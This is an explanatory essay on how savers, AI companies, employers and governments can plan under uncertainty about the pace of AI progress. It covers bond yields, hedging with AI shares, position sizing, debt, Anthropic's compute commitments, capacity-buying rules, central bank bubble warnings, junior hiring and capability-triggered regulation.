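The real yield on 30-year inflation-protected US government bonds rose from −0.6% at the end of 2021 to 2.91% in July 2026, the highest since the government reintroduced them in 2010 (Richter, 2026, *30-Year Treasury Yield still 5.06%, 30-Year TIPS Yield Highest since 2010 Reintroduction*). By August it was above 3%. Expected inflation stayed at about 2.4%, so nearly all of the recent rise in ordinary yields came from higher real yields (the Chinese financial site 金融界, 2026, *AI基建债券“吸金黑洞”推升实际收益率，全球经济与股市繁荣面临“资本稀缺”考验*).

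Several causes besides AI could explain the rise in real yields. The 2021 figure was unusually low because the Federal Reserve was buying so many of these bonds, as Richter explains. Econbrowser's *Major Shocks, Major Real Interest Rate Increases* (2026) points to jumps in real yields after President Trump's tariff announcement and after the start of the US–Iran war. Governments are also borrowing heavily, and the US deficit is about 6% of GDP.

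AI companies' own borrowing also raises interest rates. *AI-driven surge in bond yields could be next risk for markets* (Robertson, 2026) links the highest real borrowing costs in over a decade to bond sales by AI companies and governments. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and similar companies sold nearly $220 billion of bonds in the first seven and a half months of 2026, about twice as much as in all of 2025. This borrowing raises rates whether or not the data centres pay off, so it is evidence only of what executives expect.

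In October, when the ordinary 10-year yield reached 5.34%, its highest since 2002, strategists at the bank ING attributed about a fifth of the recent rise to AI, and most of that fifth to expectations of faster growth. They thought inflation and government deficits mattered more (The News International, *AI is quietly driving US Treasury yields higher*, 2026).

A more direct test is whether yields move when AI improves. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026) examines 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. Yields fell by more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities and stayed lower for about six weeks. The falls came mainly around the 17 releases after which forecasters on Metaculus expected general AI sooner. The pattern holds if any single date is left out, but it loses statistical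 significance if certain sets of two or three dates are left out.

So good news about AI came with lower rates, the opposite of what the basic formula predicts. Taken literally, the formula implies that each release made investors expect slightly slower growth, or a smaller chance of extinction or limitless plenty. Andrews and Farboodi also consider other explanations. Gains from AI may go to wealthy households that save much of their income, or workers who expect to lose out may want safe bonds. Lustig, Kung and Paron, in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, suggest that AI may improve the government's finances and so make its bonds safer. Björkegren (2025), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, complicates all of these explanations by finding that yields fell after companies released closed models but rose after releases of models that anyone can download.

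Savers therefore can't use bond yields to predict when transformative AI will arrive, but yields do set the terms for anyone saving or borrowing now. Money that earns 2.91% a year above inflation grows about 2.4-fold in real terms over 30 years, whereas at the −0.6% of late 2021 it would have shrunk by a sixth.

### AI shares as insurance for a job

Someone who fears that AI will take their job can buy shares in companies that would profit from AI. If AI does well, the shares might rise as their wages disappear. Most working people's future wages are worth far more than their savings, so it makes sense to consider the two together.

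Some evidence suggests that growth in the use of AI agents can benefit a firm's shareholders while reducing its job openings. *The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market* (Borri, Cheremukhin and colleagues, 2026) finds that firms whose shares do better when the use of AI agents grows faster later advertise fewer jobs. A typical difference between firms in how their shares respond corresponds to only about 2% fewer advertised jobs over six months, and advertised wages did not fall.

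The hedge can fail even if AI succeeds. Many of the gains may go to founders and early investors, whose stakes the public can't buy, or to companies that don't exist yet. Competition may force companies to pass the savings on to customers instead of shareholders. Rapid growth could also hurt share prices by raising interest rates, which would make future profits worth less today. Chow and colleagues consider the net effect on share prices ambiguous. Andrews and Farboodi found that the S&P 500 and Nvidia's shares reacted little around the model releases that moved bond yields.

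A bust is the more immediate danger. If AI disappoints, AI shares will fall, and so will employment in the businesses that depend on the boom. An electrician who builds data centres and puts their savings into AI shares could lose work and savings at the same time. For a translator with the same shares, the risks to work and savings are more likely to offset each other, because translators would benefit if AI failed. But a bust could also cause a recession that reduces the translator's work. Anyone with an ordinary index fund already owns a good deal of AI, since the largest technology companies make up much of the market.

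### What is already in the price

Insurance against AI is worth buying only at a reasonable price, and other investors want it too. *Hedging the Singularity* (Chen, 2026) models what happens when many of them do. In the model's main example, a sudden advance in AI makes the economy 50% larger but leaves the typical household 25% poorer. Dividends on AI shares rise 3.2-fold, while dividends on other shares rise by only 20%.

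In one economic model, investors bid up the price of AI shares because they pay most when an AI advance has left households poorest. If such an advance has a 1% chance of happening each year, AI shares cost 26.5 times their annual dividend and other shares 13.3 times. At those prices, $100 of AI shares would pay about $3.77 a year in dividends, and $100 of other shares would pay about $7.52.

| Yearly chance of the advance | AI shares, before and after | Other shares, before and after |
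|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $9.60, then $30.80 | $10.20, then $12.20 |
| 0.5% | $6.50, then $20.60 | $9.00, then $10.80 |
| 1% | $3.80, then $12.10 | $7.50, then $9.00 |

When few people expect the advance, AI shares are nearly free insurance. They pay almost as much as other shares in normal times and two and a half times as much after the advance. Once investors believe the yearly chance is 1%, the buyer gives up half of their dividends in every normal year in return for about a third more after the advance. Someone who agrees with the market about AI therefore pays full price for protection, and the shares are a bargain only for someone who thinks the market has underestimated either AI's progress or its effect on these companies' profits.

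An AI system wrote most of the paper from Chen's outline. Chen says one of the paper's propositions is wrong as written, though the prices do not depend on it. The figures are illustrations rather than estimates. Real AI shares are expensive partly because buyers expect the companies' profits to grow, and nobody can tell how much of the price is a premium for insurance.

### Position size and ruin

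An investment that makes money on average can still ruin someone who puts too much into it. Suppose an investment is equally likely to triple or to lose 80%. On average it gains 60%, so someone who cared only about the average would invest all their savings. The table shows what happens to each $100 of savings.

| Share of savings in the bet | After a win | After a loss | Average | After one win and one loss |
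|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | $150 | $80 | $115 | $120 |
| 50% | $200 | $60 | $130 | $120 |
| 75% | $250 | $40 | $145 | $100 |
| 100% | $300 | $20 | $160 | $60 |

The average result rises with the size of the bet, but only because of rare runs of wins. Someone who wins as often as they lose ends up poorer if they stake everything each time, and does best if they stake 37.5% of their money. A person whose satisfaction rises with the logarithm of their wealth would choose the same stake for a single bet.

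Real households face a tighter limit, because they may need the money at the moment the bet fails. Let S be a household's total savings, N the amount it must still have after a crash, and L the fraction that AI shares might lose. If the rest of the savings keep their value, the largest share it can safely hold in AI shares is

(1 − N/S) / L

Suppose a household would need $40,000 to get through a year without work, and that AI shares might fall by 80% at the same time. If it has $80,000 in savings, it can hold up to $50,000 (62.5%) in AI shares and still have $40,000 left after the fall. If it has $50,000 in savings, the limit is $12,500 (25%). If it has $40,000 or less, it can't afford to hold any.

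Most people can buy little protection this way. If the shares triple, the household with $12,500 in them gains $25,000, which covers about seven and a half months of spending. To cover ten years, it would need $200,000 in the shares before they tripled. People with modest savings and jobs exposed to AI need this insurance most but can least afford it, while a wealthy investor can buy enough shares to make a difference without risking money needed for living expenses.

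### Debt

Borrowers could lose their wages to AI and still owe payments every month while politicians argue about how to share the gains. This risk should worry people who expect AI to change everything and are tempted to borrow because they think they will be rich or dead before the debt matters.

Borrowing to buy AI shares is even more dangerous, because it can ruin the investor even if the forecast is right. Someone who buys $100,000 of shares with $50,000 of their own money has nothing left after a 50% fall. The lender will usually force a sale before then, so a later recovery won't help.

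Whether a loan's interest rate is fixed matters more than usual, because rates could rise years before the borrower sees any benefit if investors come to expect much faster growth. On a new 25-year variable-rate mortgage, a rise from 5% to 8% would increase the monthly payment on each $100,000 borrowed from about $585 to $772, or by nearly a third. Borrowers who had fixed their rate for the whole term would pay no more.

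The reverse applies to people who lend at a fixed rate. Richter notes that a 30-year US government bond sold in August 2020 at a yield of 1.4% was worth about 48 cents on the dollar in July 2026. The government will pay what it owes on long-term bonds, but anyone who has to sell early could lose half their money.

Repaying debt early earns a guaranteed return equal to the interest saved, which is attractive if AI progress is slow or stalls. But the money is hard to get back. A household that puts its last $20,000 into the mortgage has less debt but no savings to live on if its wages stop, and banks rarely lend to people who have just lost their job.

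### Pensions

Governments usually reward pension saving with lower taxes, and many employers contribute too. In exchange, savers give up access to the money, which is a real drawback for someone who may need to retrain at 45. How much access they lose depends on the country. In the United Kingdom, most people can't touch a private pension before 55, or 57 from April 2028. In the United States, savers can generally take money out before 59½ if they pay income tax and a 10% penalty. They can also withdraw their own contributions to a Roth IRA, an account funded from taxed income, at any time without paying the tax or the penalty.

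The 10% American penalty for withdrawing pension money early often costs less than it seems to. A worker who pays 24% tax on their last $1,000 of salary can either pay the tax and put $760 in an ordinary account, or put the full $1,000 in a traditional pension. If they lose their job and withdraw the pension money early, in a year when they pay only 12% tax, the tax and penalty take 22%. That leaves $780, slightly more than the $760 they would have put in the ordinary account. If their employer had also contributed $500 that the worker was entitled to keep, they would have $1,170.

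Even a saver who doubts they will ever retire may want to contribute enough to get the employer's full contribution. The case for contributing more than that weakens as the chance of needing the money early rises, and it is weakest where the law forbids early withdrawal altogether. Pensions can also help in a bad transition, because American law protects many pension accounts from creditors in a bankruptcy, and some benefit and financial-aid systems ignore pensions when they decide whether an applicant is poor enough to qualify.

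### Cash reserves

Cash earns little, but its value doesn't fall when share prices or pay do. It also lets people act on the signposts they have chosen, for instance by leaving a shrinking occupation before others do.

| | Fast progress | Slow progress | Stalled progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed-rate debt | Easy to repay if income survives, ruinous if it doesn't | An ordinary burden | Heavy if a bust costs the borrower their job |
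| Variable-rate debt | Payments may rise before incomes do | Depends mostly on inflation | Payments may fall if investment dries up |
| Pension | Owner may need the money before the rules allow it | Tax relief and employer money pay off | Still needed in full, though its shares may fall for years |
| Cash | Buys time to retrain or move | Falls behind other assets | Covers a job search without a sale of cheap shares |

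A cash reserve costs little. A household that keeps $20,000 in an account that only matches inflation, when it could earn 3 percentage points more elsewhere, gives up $600 a year. In return, it can get through several months without wages, whether it loses them because of AI, the collapse of an AI boom or illness.

Many households would have to build that reserve before considering the other choices. In the Federal Reserve survey that Quiroz-Gutierrez cites, 55% of American adults had saved enough to cover three months' expenses, down from 59% in 2021, and fewer than half could pay a $2,000 bill from savings.

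## Commitments by companies and governments

Companies and governments can spread their risk more easily than individuals. A student takes one degree, but a university can open several courses and close those that attract too few applicants. However, organisations usually commit more money for longer periods and are slower to change course. Their projects may also be less independent than they look. If ten projects each have a 30% chance of failing for unrelated reasons, the chance that all ten fail is about one in 170,000. If they all depend on continued growth in AI, that chance could be close to 30%.

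The people who decide may not bear most of the loss. Anthropic's founders will hold a special share with 50.1% of the votes on ordinary matters, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi's close reading of the prospectus for the company's planned stock-market listing. Outside shareholders will therefore risk their money without being able to outvote the founders on those matters. TechCentral.ie's *ECB fears AI bubble and draws comparison with dotcom crash* reports a warning from the European Central Bank that a rush of new listings can shift risk onto less experienced investors.

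### Amodei's account of buying capacity

AI companies have to order computing capacity a year or two before they know how much customers will want. Amodei described the problem to Patel on the Dwarkesh Podcast in early 2026. Anthropic's revenue had been growing tenfold a year and had reached an annual rate of about $10 billion. If that growth continued, the rate would reach $100 billion by the end of 2026 and $1 trillion by the end of 2027. To meet that demand, Anthropic would have had to commit to about $1 trillion of computing capacity a year for five years. If revenue then came to only $800 billion, Amodei said, nothing could save the company from bankruptcy.

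Small errors in the assumed growth rate produce large errors in projected revenue. Anthropic's revenue would be $250 billion at the end of 2027 if it grew fivefold a year, and $100 billion if tenfold growth came a year late. Amodei therefore bought enough computing capacity for strong growth but not for two more years of tenfold growth, and accepted that Anthropic might have to turn customers away.

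Patel objected that someone who expects AI as capable as a "country of geniuses" within one to three years should buy far more. He thought Amodei's caution better suited someone who expected to wait ten years. Amodei answered that a company betting on mid-2027 would go bankrupt if the breakthrough came in mid-2028. His answer is sound, because even a confident forecaster can be wrong by a year. His modest orders are therefore weak evidence that he doubts his forecast.

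His $800 billion example is probably too pessimistic. Anthropic would be $200 billion short in the first year, and the $132 billion it held in cash and short-term investments in June 2026 would cover about eight months of the shortfall. But investors might well lend to a company whose sales had grown 80-fold in two years, though they would be much less likely to rescue one with $250 billion in revenue and a $1 trillion bill.

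Capacity that customers don't use still has some value, because a developer can use it for research. In a simplified example from Amodei, a company pays $100 billion a year for computing capacity and plans to use half for research and half to serve customers, who pay $150 billion. The table extends his example to other levels of demand.

| Revenue from customers | Capacity that serves them | Capacity left for research | Profit |
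|---|---|---|---|
| $75 billion | $25 billion | $75 billion | −$25 billion |
| $100 billion | $33 billion | $67 billion | 0 |
| $150 billion | $50 billion | $50 billion | $50 billion |
| $200 billion | $67 billion | $33 billion | $100 billion |

When demand is low, the company can do more research than it planned but may not be able to pay for it. The research might produce a better model that brings customers back, though perhaps too late to pay this year's bill.

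### What Anthropic has promised to pay

Anthropic's revenue grew by 145% in the second quarter of 2026 and 45% in the third, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. Third-quarter revenue was $16.8 billion, an annual rate of about $67 billion. Another quarter of 45% growth would raise that rate to $97 billion, close to the tenfold increase that Amodei had been unwilling to rely on.

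Published totals for Anthropic's commitments differ because some contracts are conditional. Observer's *Dario Amodei’s Anthropic IPO Faces a Test Beyond the A.I. Market* (2026) gives $518 billion over a decade, based on a leaked draft of the prospectus, and says Anthropic owes about 80% of it whether or not customers use the capacity. That is about $414 billion, close to the $417 billion in firm commitments that Yeni Şafak reports. According to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026), a New York Times tally reaches $807 billion by including agreements that depend on conditions such as how much capacity suppliers deliver.

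Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) estimates that Anthropic's five largest deals would cost about $103 billion a year once suppliers have delivered everything. If Anthropic's revenue kept growing by 45% a quarter, it would match that cost in a little more than one quarter. At 20% a year, it would take more than two years. Anthropic would also have to pay its staff and other suppliers.

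According to The Indian Express, customers who were already paying Anthropic a year earlier now spend about nine times as much. But more than 80% of the company's revenue in a recent quarter came from models less than six months old, and Epoch AI estimates that freely downloadable models are only about four months behind. If Anthropic's models stopped improving, rivals could soon offer something similar for less. A slowdown in AI progress could therefore reduce Anthropic's income while its bills stayed the same.

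### The capacity rule

Economists have a standard rule for buying stock or capacity before demand is known. Let C be the profit lost when the company is one unit short, and let D be the loss on one unit that nobody uses. If F is the probability that demand turns out to be lower than the amount bought, one more unit is worth buying as long as

(1 − F) × C > F × D

The company should therefore keep buying until

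F = C / (C + D)

If a surplus costs three times as much as a shortage, F is 1/4, and the company should buy enough to meet the 25th percentile of demand. The table applies the rule to a forecast with a median of 100 units and an 80% range from 33 to 300, assuming the logarithm of demand follows a bell curve.

| Cost of a surplus compared with a shortage | Percentile of demand to buy for | Units to buy |
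|---|---|---|
| One-ninth | 90th | 300 |
| One-third | 75th | 178 |
| Equal | 50th | 100 |
| Three times | 25th | 56 |
| Nine times | 10th | 33 |

Two companies with the same forecast but different costs could thus sensibly buy amounts that differ more than threefold. Outsiders can infer little about a company's forecast from the size of its orders unless they also know its costs.

A company that buys only enough to meet the 25th percentile of its demand forecast should expect to run short three times out of four. Anthropic says customers have consistently wanted more than it could supply. A company that considers a surplus much worse than a shortage will usually run short, so unmet demand doesn't show that Anthropic bought too little.

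### Why the risk of bankruptcy calls for buying less

The rule treats each surplus unit as equally costly, but a surplus big enough to bankrupt the company also wipes out its future profits.

Suppose a unit of capacity costs $1 billion a year and brings in $2 billion if customers use it. There is a 25% chance customers want 20 units, a 50% chance they want 100, and a 25% chance they want 200. Each surplus unit loses the company $1 billion, and each missing unit costs it $1 billion in profit, so under the rule it should buy 100 units. But if customers want only 20, the company takes in $40 billion and owes $100 billion, and it goes bankrupt if it has only $30 billion in reserve.

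If the company buys 70 units instead, it survives the worst case but uses up its reserve. Its expected profit this year drops from $60 billion to $45 billion, but it avoids a 25% chance of losing all its later profits. Buying less is better if those later profits are worth more than $60 billion, because a quarter of $60 billion is the $15 billion it gives up this year.

Shareholders have less reason to be cautious, since they don't have to cover a bankrupt company's debts. If the company buys 100 units and fails, they lose the $30 billion reserve and its creditors lose another $30 billion. Buying less benefits shareholders only if later profits are worth more than $90 billion. If those profits are worth $75 billion, shareholders gain from a gamble that makes the combined position of shareholders and creditors worse.

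A company can lower these risks by paying for an option on extra capacity. The earlier forecast had a median of 100, and a surplus cost three times as much as a shortage. If a supplier will reserve a unit for a non-refundable fee of a fifth of the profit the unit would earn, the best plan is to commit to only 28 units instead of 56 and reserve another 178. The company risks less and can serve far more customers if demand is high.

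Someone still has to build those units before demand is known, so the option moves the risk to the supplier. Suppliers have little reason to accept that risk while capacity is scarce, which may be why most of Anthropic's contracts are noncancelable. Options will probably be cheapest after a slump, when AI companies are least interested in buying them.

### The claim that underbuilding is the greater risk

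The largest technology companies make the opposite argument. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told investors in July 2024 that underinvesting was a dramatically greater risk than overinvesting, partly because Google could find other uses for the equipment. *拆解科技巨頭最新財報* (劉, 2026) describes the same attitude across the industry in April 2026. Mark Zuckerberg said in October that Meta had committed up to $200 billion to AI before anyone could tell him it would work (Dina, 2026, *Zuckerberg admits Meta spent $200B on AI without knowing it would work*).

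Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft together spent more than $210 billion on equipment and buildings in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that they expect to spend $720–740 billion for the full year. Their free cash flow, the cash left after running costs and investment, fell by 70% to $62 billion over the past twelve months. According to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026), Bank of America estimates that the largest builders could spend up to $1,163 billion in 2027, and that their cash flow would then be about negative $163 billion.

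These companies have some good reasons to build more than Anthropic would. Their other businesses can absorb a loss, whereas Anthropic earns nearly all its revenue from AI. Building too much also costs them little if they can easily sell the surplus, and Zuckerberg told investors in July that other companies had offered to buy Meta's capacity for well above what it cost, according to The Business Times' *Meta’s Zuckerberg defends AI bets to sceptical investors* (2026).

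But those offers came during a shortage. If demand for AI fell everywhere, the same buyers would have spare capacity too. A company also can't keep most of the equipment until demand recovers. Google says servers and networking equipment make up about 65% of its investment in technical infrastructure and generally have useful lives of six years.

Competition also gives each company reason to build for high demand, because a company that runs short may lose customers to a rival. The industry as a whole loses much less when that happens, since most of those customers still buy from another company. If four companies each build enough to serve 40% of the market, together they will have 60% more capacity than the market needs, even if all four forecast total demand perfectly. Overbuilding can therefore be the greater risk for the economy even when each company has more to lose from underbuilding.

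Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told investors that spreading the spending over 25 years might be more convenient, but that Amazon's opportunity did not allow it. He said the company could fund its plan. That may be true, but the smaller firms that lend to or supply data-centre builders have fewer financial resources.

### Warnings from central banks

The Bank of England described the financing of AI as "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" in its November *Financial Stability Report* (2026). It estimated that the big technology companies' debts and off-balance-sheet commitments exceed $4 trillion, according to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). Off-balance-sheet commitments include guarantees and leases that a company has promised to honour but does not count among its debts.

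Google and Amazon own shares in Anthropic, supply its computing capacity and resell its models, an example of circular financing. If demand for AI disappoints, their Anthropic shares will lose value, Anthropic may be unable to pay for the capacity it promised to buy, and the two companies will find it harder to repay what they borrowed to build that capacity. The International Monetary Fund calls this a possible "triple whammy", Yeni Şafak reports.

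A sharp fall in AI shares would hurt people who never invested in AI. The Bank of England estimated in July that it could cut UK GDP by as much as 2.2 percentage points (LBC, *Rapid AI advances increasing financial stability risks, Bank of England warns*, 2026). The ECB warned in November that borrowing to build AI infrastructure could spread losses from shares to bonds, and that cheaper models could upset the "ambitious earnings expectations" behind share prices (The Brussels Times, *Eurozone faces dual threat of sovereign debt shifts and AI market turmoil*, 2026).

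None of these warnings depends on AI progress slowing down. AI could keep improving while competition pushed prices so low that the builders couldn't repay their debts. The price of processing a given amount of text has fallen by 97% since the end of 2024. Morningstar analyst Malik Ahmed Khan points out that total spending on AI could still hold up if usage grows enough. However, that would not guarantee any particular company's income.

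The telecoms boom of the late 1990s is a useful comparison. Companies laid cables based on the widely repeated claim that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days, but the mathematician Andrew Odlyzko found that it was doubling about once a year. Over two years, the claimed rate implied roughly 158-fold growth, while the true rate implied fourfold growth. Several of the companies went bankrupt, including Global Crossing and WorldCom, though accounting fraud also contributed to WorldCom's collapse. The internet still transformed the economy, and other companies later bought the unused cables cheaply. An AI bust would leave less of value behind, because chips lose their value much faster than cables.

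The central banks' warnings are more useful to a lender or regulator deciding how large a loss it must be able to survive than to an investor deciding when to sell. The banks do not give a date for a crash, and someone who sold all their AI shares at the first warning could have missed large gains.

### Employers and junior staff

An employer that cuts junior hiring because it expects AI to do the work is betting that AI will soon be able to do senior work too. If it can't, the employer will need experienced people whom nobody has trained. The payroll records that Brynjolfsson and colleagues studied are consistent with some employers already making this bet, though the cause of the pattern in those records is disputed.

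Suppose it costs an employer $50,000 to train a junior, after subtracting the value of the work they do meanwhile. Suppose also that in five years it will cost $150,000 more to hire an experienced person from outside than to promote one. If p is the chance that AI will do the senior job by then, and every trainee stays, training breaks even when

50,000 = (1 − p) × 150,000

The break-even probability is 67%, so the employer should train the junior unless it thinks AI is more likely than that to take over the job. If only half the trainees stay, the break-even probability drops to 33%. If fewer than a third stay, training loses money even without AI.

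Trainees who leave usually take their skills to another employer, so the break-even probability for the whole industry may still be close to 67%. If everyone puts p at 50%, each employer that keeps half its trainees will stop training, although the industry would be better off if they all continued. If AI progress then stalls, these employers will bid against one another for the same few experienced workers.

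Some companies that cut staff too quickly have had to reverse course. Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced in July 2025 that it would cut 45 customer-service jobs after introducing a voice bot. The staff union said that calls were increasing, and in August the bank apologised and cancelled the cuts. The payments company Klarna said in 2024 that its AI assistant was doing the work of 700 agents. In 2025 its chief executive admitted that focusing too much on cost had lowered service quality, and Klarna began recruiting people again. Klarna had gone too far, but AI was still useful to it. It kept the assistant, which it said was doing the work of more than 800 agents by the end of 2025.

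Both companies noticed the problem quickly because customers complained or queues grew, and they could find customer-service staff within months. A company that stops hiring trainee engineers might not notice a problem for five years, and would then need several more years to train replacements.

IBM, by contrast, announced in February 2026 that it planned to triple entry-level hiring in the United States that year. It rewrote the jobs so that junior programmers would do less routine coding and spend more time with customers. This costs more than a hiring freeze if AI soon takes over those jobs too. But the new staff would learn skills that today's AI lacks, so IBM would lose less than a company that trained new staff in routine coding.

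An employer can also hire fewer trainees rather than none. If it normally hires 20 a year and cuts that to eight, it still has people who can teach the next group, which makes it easier to expand later than if it had stopped hiring trainees completely.

### Employers and old processes

An employer that changes nothing also takes a risk. In August 2024 Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, said that an AI tool had cut the time for a typical upgrade of the company's Java software from 50 working days to a few hours. He estimated it had saved 4,500 years of developers' work. Amazon sells the tool, so its figures may overstate the savings. Even so, a company with thousands of similar programs would have paid a great deal to keep upgrading them by hand.

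A late adopter loses the savings it could have made while waiting, but it also avoids some failed experiments and usually pays less for a better tool. Waiting does more harm when a company needs a long time to prepare. The Observer article, whose writer works with large businesses, reports that many have only basic uses of AI and little or no infrastructure to run more important systems. If such a company needs two years to prepare and starts only when everyone agrees that AI works, it won't be ready until two years after that.

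Much of that preparation is useful even if AI stops improving. Written procedures help new employees as well as AI agents. Automated tests also catch people's mistakes, and managers can use records of how long each task takes to find where money is being wasted. But dismissing everyone who understands the old process makes sense only if the new one works. An employer that uses AI for important decisions is also responsible for the AI's errors, so it needs someone who can recognise them.

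AI prices have fallen so fast that a customer who had signed a ten-year contract at 2024 prices would now be overpaying. Employers can usually avoid long commitments by paying for AI as they use it and keeping their systems compatible with several suppliers. This makes long commitments riskier for AI companies, which have ten-year bills but customers who can leave within months.

### Scenario planning by governments

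Governments have started to plan for several rates of AI progress. In 2023 the UK Government Office for Science published five scenarios for 2030, including one in which AI disappoints. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, published *Exploring Possible AI Trajectories through 2030* in 2026. It sets out four possibilities, in which progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 experts, describes a slowdown, continued growth and a dramatic acceleration as all plausible by 2030.

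These reports are most useful when officials test a particular policy against every scenario, which is a simple form of robust decision making. For example, a finance ministry could ask how a pension system funded by a tax on wages would cope if the share of adults in the labour force fell from 62% to 55%, as Karger and colleagues' economists expect under rapid progress. If average pay stayed the same, the tax would raise about 11% less. Officials can work out whether the pension system could cope without knowing how likely the fall in participation is.

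However, scenarios without probabilities let a minister easily choose the most convenient one, as Ord fears. They also don't help officials decide how much to spend on each. Officials could reduce both problems by publishing how likely a scenario must be for each large project to break even, which would at least show the public what a minister is assuming.

### Rules that take effect when a capability appears

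A government that doesn't know when AI will become dangerous can still write a rule that applies only when a model passes a stated test. For example, the rule might require a developer to improve its security before it continues to train any model that can substantially help someone build a biological weapon. Such a rule would burden developers little if AI never reaches that level, and it would already be in place if AI reaches it next year.

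Companies already have voluntary rules of this kind. In May 2025 Anthropic applied stricter security and safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer rule out that the model had reached the relevant threshold. Acting without proof is sensible when a missed danger would be much worse than a false alarm.

Such rules depend on reliable measurements. Anthropic said it had not crossed the research-speed threshold in its safety policy, but METR, a well-placed evaluator, thought it plausible that it already had. Crossing that threshold has little consequence for the company. Companies and evaluators would probably disagree more about a threshold that halted a profitable product.

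A threshold also has to leave time to respond. If people need a year to put safeguards in place and the time horizon doubles every 4.3 months, it will grow about sevenfold in the meantime, so the threshold would have to be about a seventh of the dangerous level. If the safeguards were ready in advance and took only a month to switch on, the threshold could be about 85% of that level. Preparing the response early lets regulators set a higher threshold, which would restrict fewer harmless models.

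The European Union's AI Act partly avoids having to measure capability by counting the calculations used in training, which is easier. It presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. This threshold goes out of date as training methods improve. If they become three times as efficient each year, a developer could build an equally capable model after three years with one twenty-seventh of the calculations. The Act therefore also lets the European Commission classify models below the threshold as posing systemic risk.

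Competition also weakens voluntary rules. Anthropic warns investors that its safety measures could slow it down compared with rivals that have none. According to thezvi, Anthropic will let outside evaluators work inside the company but won't slow down unilaterally. A legal requirement would remove much of that disadvantage, at least among companies subject to it. It would also have to cover models used only internally, or developers could avoid it by delaying a release.

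Governments can also tie a policy to outcomes, such as unemployment, instead of AI capability. In the United States, a federal programme extends unemployment benefits when a state's unemployment among insured workers rises far enough. Such a programme would help people whether they lost their jobs to AI or to the collapse of the AI boom, and nobody would have to decide which had happened. But a policy tied to outcomes would come too late to prevent a disaster, so it suits job losses better than cyberattacks or weapons.

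### Which measures are bets

| Measure | If AI progress is fast | If AI progress stalls | Judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing of unreleased models by outside evaluators | Gives governments earlier warning | Shows that stricter rules can wait | Helps in every scenario |
| Better computer security for hospitals, banks and utilities | Protects against AI agents | Protects against human attackers | Helps in every scenario |
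| Larger financial reserves at banks | Cover losses in industries that AI disrupts | Cover losses from an AI bust | Helps in every scenario |
| Benefits that rise with unemployment | Support workers displaced by AI | Support workers in a recession | Helps in every scenario |
| Subsidies for training junior staff | Partly wasted | Prevent a shortage of experienced workers | A modest bet on slow progress |
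| Large cuts to training or university places | Save money | Cause shortages that take years to fix | A bet on fast progress |
| Long government guarantees for data centres | Secure scarce capacity | Leave taxpayers paying for idle buildings | A bet on fast progress |

A measure that helps in every scenario can still be too expensive. Larger reserves make banks safer but may raise the cost of loans. The Bank of England proposed in July to relax one of its capital requirements, even as it warned of growing risks from AI. It considers British banks resilient, and regulators can reasonably disagree about how much protection is enough.

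Governments can also make an investment less risky by changing its design. If a government pays for a power line to a remote data centre and the developer pulls out, the line may be nearly worthless. A line through an industrial area could serve factories instead, so it would keep much of its value even if the government had been wrong about AI.
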